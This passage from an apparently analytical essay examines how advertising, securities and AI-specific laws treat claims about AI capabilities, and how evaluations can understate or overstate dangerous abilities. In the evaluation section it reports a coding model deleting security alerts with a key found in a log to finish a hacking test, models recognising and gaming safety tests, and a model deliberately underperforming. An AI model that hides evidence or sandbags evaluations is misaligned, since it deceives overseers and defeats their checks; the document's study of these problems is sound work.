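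Section 11 penalises both exaggeration and omission in offering documents because either can make buyers pay too much. Suppose a developer sells shares at $50 that would have fetched $40 if buyers had known the truth. The developer may have invented a capability, leading buyers to expect sales that will never come, or hidden a dangerous one, so that buyers didn't account for possible lawsuits, government restrictions or lost customers. In either case, buyers can seek compensation for the fall in value, except for any part that the company can show had another cause.

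This gives companies a strong reason to warn about everything, which can make the most important risks hard to find in a long list. Since 2020 the SEC has required a summary of no more than two pages when the risk section exceeds 15 pages.

The warnings are also written for shareholders. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus. Securities law does cover harm to the public when it could affect the value of the shares, for instance through lawsuits from injured hospital patients. But shareholders can lose only what they invested. They would be left with nothing whether a disaster cost ten times the company's value or a thousand times its value, so a company has little reason to distinguish between them in its prospectus.

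## Advertising self-regulation, state action, and British and European law

The FTC's AI-washing cases have mostly involved small companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft have instead had to defend their AI advertising before the National Advertising Division (NAD), which can't fine anyone. The advertising industry set up the NAD in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, which runs it.

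### How the National Advertising Division works

Most NAD cases begin when a company challenges a competitor's advertisement. NAD starts about a fifth of its cases itself, including all of its AI cases, according to the law firm Katten. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists what NAD looks for, including advertisements that exploit people's fears, raise new issues or make claims that consumers can't check.

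The advertiser submits its evidence, and the National Advertising Division (NAD) decides whether that evidence provides a reasonable basis for the claim, using much the same factors as the FTC. If the advertiser promises to drop a claim permanently, NAD doesn't rule on it but holds the company to the promise. A company that loses can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, which heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld NAD's decision every time.

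NAD made 92 decisions in 2025 on whether advertisers had support for their claims, and approved all the claims in only six. This doesn't show that most advertising is misleading, because competitors and NAD's own staff pick out claims that look weak.

Companies can refuse to take part in an NAD review or ignore its result. NAD can then refer the matter to a government agency, usually the FTC, as it did 12 times in 2025. The advertising lawyers' network GALA reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, has said the agency will keep accepting these referrals.

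### Apple and features that had not arrived

Apple began selling the iPhone 16 in September 2024, and much of its advertising was about a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The web page for these features had "Available Now" at the top. The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) lists their release dates. The first features came out in late October, image generators and a link to ChatGPT on 11 December, and a tool for sorting notifications on 31 March 2025. A better version of the voice assistant Siri, which was supposed to understand what was on the screen and act across several apps, had still not been released when NAD closed the case that April.

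Apple pointed to a footnote saying that some features would come in later software updates. NAD found this inadequate, because the footnote led to small print at the bottom of the page that contradicted the headline. Most of the features had arrived by the time of the decision, but Apple needed support for "Available Now" when it first made the claim.

Apple permanently withdrew a video advertisement for the new Siri. It also put a bold notice under each claim about Siri saying that the feature was in development and would come in a future update. NAD accepted this. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since arrived, but said it would follow the recommendations.

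### Demonstrations that flatter the product

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video of the model recognising drawings, interpreting gestures and spotting a sleight-of-hand trick. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, a caption at the start said that sequences had been shortened, but viewers had to click "more" under the video to learn that Google had also reduced the delay before Gemini's answers and shortened the answers.

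The National Advertising Division (NAD) asked whether a Google demonstration video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it no longer appears in search results, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). People can still watch it alongside a blog post about how Google made it. NAD did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

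A demonstration can also show that a feature works without showing how often it works. Horizon Brands sold a baby monitor that was supposed to recognise laughing and crying. It gave NAD video demonstrations and summaries of internal tests, in which accuracy averaged about 89% for laughter and 78% for crying. If the 78% is the share of cries that the monitor detected, the monitor missed more than one in five.

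According to BBB National Programs (2025), NAD thought the testing too limited to support these claims. The camera also had to be a certain distance from the baby, with the baby in the frame. NAD told Horizon to disclose the limits and stop saying that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety. It accepted "AI-powered" based on product inspection reports and evidence about the monitor's chip. This suggests that a company needs much less evidence to say a product contains AI than to say what the AI can do.

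### Microsoft and users' impressions

Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of people using its Copilot assistant "say they are more productive" over six, ten and more than ten weeks, respectively. The figures came from a survey of 885 users at companies that had bought Copilot. The National Advertising Division concluded in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that the survey measured only perceived productivity. It thought people might give favourable answers because they knew Copilot was meant to make them productive. METR's first trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

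Microsoft attributed the figures to users with the word "say", but NAD held that this was not enough because the exact percentages and time periods still made the claim look objective. This seems strict, since the advertisement reported the survey's results correctly. But NAD let Microsoft choose between dropping the claim and disclosing its basis, so companies can still advertise what users think if they explain where the figures come from. For example, Microsoft could write, "In our survey of 885 Copilot users, 75% of those who had used it for more than ten weeks felt more productive." This could still mislead if people who found Copilot useless had stopped using it before the tenth week.

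Microsoft removed five other figures during the inquiry, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected three-year return on investment of 112% to 457%. NAD didn't examine the evidence for them.

Microsoft used the name Copilot for both the assistant inside Word and PowerPoint and a separate chat tool, and said the product worked "seamlessly" across a customer's data. But the chat tool could produce only text, which users had to copy into a document or presentation themselves. NAD recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose this limitation.

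NAD was more lenient about file sizes. Copilot could summarise about 80,000 words at most and rewrite about 3,000, and the advertisements mentioned neither limit. Microsoft's records showed that very few requests failed because a file was too big, and few customers complained, so NAD did not ask for a disclosure. These records are useful evidence of whether a limit matters to existing users, but they can't show how many buyers would have decided differently if they had known about it.

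Microsoft argued that business customers could ask questions during a sales process that typically took nine months. NAD replied that a sales process can't correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer in. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

### Is a product's name a capability claim?

Tesla sold driver assistance software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Both products need a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused the company of misleading buyers with these names.

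Tesla's lawyer said the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers must supervise the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla had long compared Autopilot to an aeroplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot. It also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally.

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla on both names. *FSD false advertising case*, a strongly critical account from the trade site Electrek, quotes her reasoning. She thought "Autopilot" exploited an ambiguity, because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention, but she didn't consider the name unambiguously false. She found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

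The judge based her decision partly on the names, but she also considered surveys of how people understood Tesla's marketing, as well as a sentence on its website saying the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla called this a statement about the future, but she noted that it was in the present tense.

The ruling treats a name like any other claim, which makes sense because many people will see the name and never read the explanation. The name "AI Doctor" would probably imply that a chatbot can do a doctor's job.

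Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. She rejected restitution because the case had not established any measurable financial loss. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

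Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also sued the DMV in state court to overturn the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied.

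A licence gives a state more leverage than most advertising regulators have, because a company that can't sell cars for a month may lose far more than it would pay in a fine. Most AI companies hold no similar licence, so states rely on general consumer laws, as Texas did in its investigation of Pieces Technologies and other states have done in suits against OpenAI.

### What private suits add

NAD couldn't order Apple to compensate anyone, but customers brought a class action accusing the company of promoting Siri features that did not exist. In May 2026 they asked a federal judge to approve a $250 million settlement. It would also provide free software updates, according to Berg (2026) in *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

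The Next Web reports payments of $25 to $95 per device and roughly 36 million eligible owners. Before legal fees, the fund could make the minimum payment on at most 10 million devices, so the parties seem to have expected that most owners wouldn't claim. The fund is still far larger than any payment in the FTC's settlements over AI technology.

Tesla's customers have had less success. In August 2025 a federal judge in the Northern District of California allowed them to sue as a class (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025). An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026 because nothing proved that all the class members had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The DMV, by contrast, did not have to show which buyers had read which page. The drivers have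 asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider. Without a class, each driver would have to bring a separate claim, which may not be worth the cost.

Private plaintiffs in California also can't win just by showing that a company had no evidence for a claim. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a state appeals court held that they must prove the claim false or misleading, and that only public officials can demand substantiation. This requirement matters less when the advertised feature doesn't exist, as in Apple's case. It would matter a great deal in a dispute over an accuracy figure, because the plaintiffs might have to test the product themselves.

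Competitors face a similar burden under the Lanham Act. They must generally show that a claim is false or misleading and that it harmed their business. When an advertisement says "tests prove" a claim, however, they can win by showing that the tests don't prove it. A competitor may have the expertise to run its own benchmark, and it can ask the court to stop the advertisement and award damages. Starting with NAD is usually cheaper because it asks the advertiser for evidence first.

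### Britain

Rule 3.7 of the CAP Code, Britain's main code for non-broadcast advertising, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before an advertisement appears. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. Bird & Bird's *AI and advertising* also cites rules 3.11 and 3.12 against exaggerating what a product can do.

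The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) gives the example of an AI diet assistant that claims to work out the nutrients in a meal from a photograph. The advertiser would need evidence that the assistant is accurate, and the advertisement might also be irresponsible if wrong answers led people to eat badly. The ASA has ruled against an advertisement for an AI product that made unauthorised medical claims and discouraged people from getting essential treatment. The ASA judges only the advertising, so it can't order a company to improve the product.

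WiggyDog advertised a toy dog with footage of what seemed to be real or AI-generated puppies. The law firm Wiggin reports that the company gave the ASA no evidence that the toy looked or behaved like the animals on screen. The ASA found the advertisement misleading and banned it in that form.

The ASA doesn't have to wait for complaints, because its monitoring system, which uses AI, processes more than three million advertisements a month. The ASA used the system to collect about 16,000 different paid advertisements for its *AI as a Marketing Term Report*, which studied how sellers use the term.

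The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose much heavier penalties. It used to need a court order to stop a misleading practice, but since 6 April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed it to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law. The CMA first sends the company a provisional notice and considers its reply. It can then order the company to stop, require it to compensate customers, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the High Court.

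The CMA opened its first eight investigations under the new power in November 2025. They concerned online prices and sales tactics, not AI. The power would also cover a false claim about accuracy in an advertisement for a consumer chatbot. It would not normally help an employer that bought hiring software, because this part of the Act protects consumers.

### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also protects consumers. Under Article 12, national courts and authorities must have the power to require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim when appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader provides no evidence or too little, the court or authority can treat the claim as inaccurate. A separate directive on misleading advertising contains a similar rule for claims made to businesses, so it would cover the hiring software. Neither rule expressly requires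 the evidence to have existed before the advertisement appeared.

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The software firm would have to tell employers if its tool was 95% accurate for office jobs but much less accurate for nursing jobs.

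These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as some medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate.

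The declaration goes to the employer, and the Act gives rejected applicants no general right to see it. It could still make false advertising easier to prove. If the firm advertised 95% but declared 82% in its instructions, a regulator could use the instructions as evidence against the advertisement.

### Who has to prove what

| System | Where the burden lies |
|---|---|
| FTC | The agency must show that the claim was false or misleading, or that the seller lacked a reasonable basis |
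| NAD | The advertiser must show that it had a reasonable basis |
| California DMV | The agency must show that the advertising was untrue or misleading |
| Private and competitor suits in the US | The plaintiff must generally show that the claim was false or misleading |
| ASA | The advertiser must produce evidence that it held before the advertisement appeared |
| CMA | The authority must establish a breach of consumer law |
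| EU consumer law | The trader must produce evidence if a court or authority demands it |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider must measure and declare accuracy without waiting for a complaint |

If the software firm had never tested its tool, NAD and the ASA could find against it because it had no evidence to send them. The FTC could use a civil investigative demand to establish that no test existed. An employer suing in California would have a harder time because it would have to prove that the tool picks the best applicant less than 95% of the time. That could mean hiring experts to decide who the best applicants were.

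## How dangerous capabilities come to be understated or exaggerated

A claim that a model can't do something is much harder to test than a claim that a hiring tool is 95% accurate, which an employer can in principle settle with a test. Testers who watch a model find an unknown flaw in a program and break in through it know that it has that ability, but if it fails a hundred times, they know only that their own instructions, tools and patience weren't enough to make it succeed.

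Repeated failures are only limited evidence that a product lacks a dangerous capability. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 1%, but only for attempts made in the same way. The estimate does not cover an attacker with better tools, who may need to succeed only once.

Evaluators also need to check a model's successes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, on simulated computer networks, including one where the model had to get past security alerts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model set off too many alerts, but then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI closed that route, the model failed, and the results table lists a fail. The model hadn't shown the stealth that OpenAI wanted to measure, but deleting the evidence of a break-in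 is also a dangerous ability, and the table doesn't record it.

### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. One simple method is to let the model work for longer. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each a little shorter than a word, and testers usually cap the number a model can use to save money.

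Limiting how many tokens a model can use in a test can hide some of its capabilities. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, with the security firm Irregular, reports tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's private hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, which most criminals could afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could take it over a capability threshold.

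A follow-up from July, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the gap in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also has a simulated network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours to break through. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped at 10 million could have truthfully reported that its model failed.

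Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. These tasks often matter most for judging danger.

The gap varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside hacking, with ten attempts at each task. The models had higher token limits, could summarise earlier work when they ran short of space, and could answer more than once. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

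| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
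| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the two large averages vary widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, probably because their usual limits were already generous. HealthBench scores barely rose, even though the limit was raised more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. If so, a low limit is especially misleading in tests of hacking.

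On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25 points when they were told whether they were right, and by nine points when they weren't. Such feedback would be an unfair advantage in an exam, but attackers usually know when they have broken into a server.

METR worries less about underestimation. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, it treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound, because AI agents rarely perform as well in the real world as on benchmarks. Both views can be right, because a low token limit can hide what a model could do on a benchmark, while the benchmark's tidy tasks exaggerate what it could do to a real company. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

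A low token limit is usually meant to save money, since even $10 per attempt adds up over hundreds of tasks and several repeats. It would look less innocent if a developer allowed 50 million tokens when measuring coding skill for its launch announcement, but 2 million when measuring whether the same model could hack. Outsiders can notice the difference only if the developer publishes its limits, and AISI found that not all organisations do.

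### Which version they test

Outside testers often receive a model before it is finished. Irregular and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called that version representative, and it may well have been, but a late change to a model can matter.

AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI's first published evaluation covered the older one. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, so anyone who relied only on the first evaluation would have underestimated the model. Anthropic supplied both versions, so it probably did not intend to mislead. Intent would be more plausible if a developer asked outsiders to test an early version, trained the model further in the same skills, and kept quoting the old result.

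Some models get no full report of their own. In 2025 a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", Fortune reported. One AI governance expert objected that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

### What counts as dangerous

Nobody can responsibly test a model by letting it attack a real hospital, so developers use substitutes. OpenAI used three for GPT-5.3-Codex:

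- hacking puzzles, which test isolated skills along routes set in advance
- a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, which leaves out flaws in operating systems
- simulated networks, which are tidier than real ones and have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

OpenAI concluded that a model could pass all three tests and still lack the ability to carry out a serious attack. This is reasonable, but developers can use the same argument to excuse almost any result. They can say that an easy test the model passed was nothing like a real attack, or that failing a hard test shows the model lacks the ability. The best protection is to decide before testing which result would count as dangerous.

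The wording of a threshold can have the same effect. OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A developer that wanted to avoid the rating could argue that the targets in its tests weren't hardened enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit grades AI companies, urges Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable.

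Deciding whether a model counts as High still takes some judgement, even with test scores. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before GPT-5.3-Codex, wasn't consistent enough. On the web benchmark OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%, a difference of about three attempts across 34 challenges with three attempts at each. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and the newer model did much better on the simulated networks, passing 12 of 15 compared with eight for the older one.

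In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI, the trading name of Elon Musk's company xAI, described the model as having "solid but sub-threshold" knowledge of biology and chemistry that could be misused. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while OpenAI gives 22.1% as the median expert's score on what appears to be the same test. SpaceXAI's biology section doesn't state what score would have crossed the threshold, so readers can't tell whether the model is weak or the threshold is high.

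SpaceXAI also said that the model refuses to help with weapons. That describes its safeguards, and a model with very dangerous knowledge could refuse too. Vague thresholds don't prove bad faith, since experts don't know exactly how much skill makes a disaster likely. It would be stronger evidence of bad faith if a developer loosened its threshold after seeing the results.

### When a refusal looks like a failure

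The same card compared models on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.0%. Opus had refused every task, according to a footnote. SpaceXAI had tested Grok without its usual safeguards.

Six days later, SpaceXAI revised the card, taking rival models' results from their developers' reports and using figures without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8's score rose from zero to 78.1%. Two models that the first version hadn't included, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than Grok. The footnote and the quick correction suggest carelessness rather than deceit. But anyone who had quoted the zero as evidence that Opus couldn't hack would have seriously understated its abilities.

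A developer can underestimate its own model if the model withholds what it knows. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 refused or gave deliberately limited answers 30% of the time, which lowered its apparent knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This may slightly overstate the model's knowledge, but attackers often find ways around refusals.

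### Late and missing reports

An accurate report can arrive too late to affect anyone's decision. In early 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still hadn't appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the system card for its research assistant, Deep Research, weeks after releasing it.

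When Google's report did appear, experts complained that it didn't mention the company's own framework for identifying dangerous capabilities. Dataconomy (2025) quotes Peter Wildeford, who said the report contained too little to verify Google's public safety commitments, and Thomas Woodside, who pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Although a single late report may be due to a backlog, repeated late reports suggest that the company doesn't treat publication as a condition of release.

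Some AI models launch without a safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model", meaning that it wasn't among the most advanced. Musk's company released Grok 4 that July without a system card. It said it had tested the model but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). The company did publish documentation for Grok 4.5, but only on 14 July 2026, six days after the model's launch on 8 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the company may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency documents.

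Published safety results are much rarer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the models, especially the early ones, may have been too weak to need much testing. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many dangerous capabilities went unreported.

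In most of these cases the developer made few claims that could be false. Google's statement that it had tested Gemini before release may well have been true. But such a statement can reassure the public without committing the company to any particular result.

### When the model holds back

The discussion so far assumes that the model was trying to do well. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models can now do this nearly as well as American ones. Models also sometimes perform below their ability. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex occasionally did so on science questions, even when it had been given no reason to.

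A failed test has three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, the testers didn't bring it out, or the model held back. More tokens and better tools help testers bring out an ability, but they may do nothing if the model is holding back. To rule that out, testers need other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or information about how the developer trained it. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, which an outside tester would have trouble checking alone.

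### Treating doubt as danger

A developer that can't show its model is below a threshold can choose to act as if the model were above it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it "cannot rule out the possibility" because the model had passed all three substitute tests.

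The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular found that the model solved 86% of its simulated network attacks but none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI needed proof of safety to release the model without extra safeguards, so the 86% result and its own tests were enough to require them. If it had instead needed proof of danger to add safeguards, the model's failure in the multi-stage test might have been reason enough to release it without them.

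OpenAI also treats its GPT-5 models as High capability in biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes this for GPT-5. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

OpenAI didn't apply this caution to AI self-improvement, where it said it could rule out a High rating. That rating would require GPT-5.3-Codex to match a good mid-career research engineer. One of the two tests OpenAI relied on used 20 real problems from its own research and scored the model on single attempts. In the simulated networks, by contrast, one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. A "ruled out" finding depends on elicitation more than any other, so its test should be at least as generous.

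Treating a model as dangerous when its abilities are uncertain can inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI monitors conversations for signs of hacking, and people who often do high-risk security work must verify their identity to keep full access, although many of them are defending networks. This approach could also give developers an excuse not to find out what their models can do. A developer can write "cannot rule out" after a few easy tests, and if it writes the same about every new model, customers and officials will learn little from the rating. But if the developer does apply the safeguards, wrongly treating a model as dangerous mostly causes inconvenience, while wrongly rating it "not capable" could leave a hospital exposed to attack.

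### Is danger a form of advertising?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the day it came out. OpenAI's system card said only that the model might reach that level. Altman turned a precaution into a claim about capability, which made the model sound more impressive.

Critics of the industry think companies routinely exaggerate dangerous capabilities. A model that can break into a bank could presumably also write the bank's software, so a warning about the first ability advertises the second. The warning may work better than an ordinary boast because it sounds like an admission. Investors hear that the company has something extraordinary, while officials hear that only careful companies should handle it and may write licensing rules or testing requirements that large companies can afford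 but start-ups can't. The warning is also nearly impossible to disprove, because if no disaster happens, the company can credit its safeguards.

The charge can be true even if no one lies, because researchers may sincerely fear what they are building while the company decides which of their fears to publicise. It is also easy to find companies describing a product's dangers and promoting it in the same document. The first version of SpaceXAI's card put Grok 4.5 at the top of a ranking of models' ability to exploit software flaws, and the card's stated main purpose was to show where the model was most useful.

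One argument against seeing warnings as advertising is that they create pressure for safeguards that annoy paying customers, and opponents can quote them in lawsuits and in campaigns for tougher laws. A company that only wanted to show off its model's skill could publish coding scores, as nearly all AI companies already do.

It is harder to tell whether companies warn of danger in order to attract strict rules that would favour them. The Future of Life Institute has urged Google DeepMind and at least one other company to bring their public policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. This suggests that the companies' lobbying is less cautious than their promises, which doesn't fit that theory but is consistent with a simpler one, that some of the warnings are for show.

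The motive behind a warning doesn't show whether it is true. A company can profit from an accurate warning, just as a smoke alarm maker profits from warning people about house fires.

Some recent warnings about AI hacking can now be checked. In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cybersecurity but expected its models to reach High soon. Three months later it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating. This is weak evidence that the warning was accurate, because OpenAI made the prediction, set the threshold and ran most of the tests.

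AISI, which has no model to sell, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, companies that warned in early 2026 that models were rapidly getting better at hacking were right.

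So far, the 2026 evidence supports the developers' claims about what their models can do much better than their warnings that this skill will lead to a catastrophe. AISI's results come from exercises, and success there doesn't show how often criminals will succeed against defended networks. The past cyberattacks that Anthropic mentioned to investors fell far short of the catastrophe it also warned about.

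## Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bans some false statements about the dangers of AI models. Unlike advertising law, which protects customers, and securities law, which protects investors, it applies no matter who hears the statement. A false assurance given privately to a government official could break SB 53, even though the FTC's test for deception doesn't cover it. The law also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is their plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

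### Which developers and dangers the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, counting any further training the developer adds after the original run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the statute's duties apply only to large developers.

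The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
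- by evading the control of its developer or user.

If a developer falsely said its model couldn't help a criminal break into a hospital, the statement would probably fall outside SB 53, because the criminal would be directing the attack. Consumer law might still apply if the statement appeared in the developer's marketing.

### What developers have to publish

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it adds when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

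Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer that published its report weeks after releasing a frontier model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now risk a penalty.

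Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A redaction probably wouldn't excuse a misleading report. For example, a developer's summary could still be a half-truth if it showed five tests that the model failed and redacted a sixth that it passed.

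### Two bans and an exception

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The statute doesn't define "materially", so a court would have to decide whose decisions a statement must be likely to affect.

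Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. American advertising law has no such exception, and its reasonable-basis rule prohibits even true claims if the advertiser lacked adequate support for them. The table applies both laws to a developer that says its model "cannot carry out a major cyberattack on its own", assuming that the claim is material.

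| The claim is | Advertising law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| True, but the developer never tested it | Unlawful | Lawful |
| False, though sound tests supported it | Unlawful | Lawful if the developer believed it |
| False, and the developer believed it without testing | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, because the belief was unreasonable |
| False, and the developer knew it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

There is a good argument for treating developers more gently than advertisers here. A seller who lacks evidence for an advertisement can say less, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish judgements about dangers that nobody can yet measure well, and some of those judgements will be wrong. If every honest mistake brought a penalty, developers would have a reason to fill their reports with qualifications.

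Under the exception, a court deciding whether a statement was reasonable would presumably still consider what tests the developer had run, how hard its testers had tried, and what they had told the people who wrote the statement. Unlike under the reasonable-basis rule, these questions arise only after the state has shown that the statement was false or misleading.

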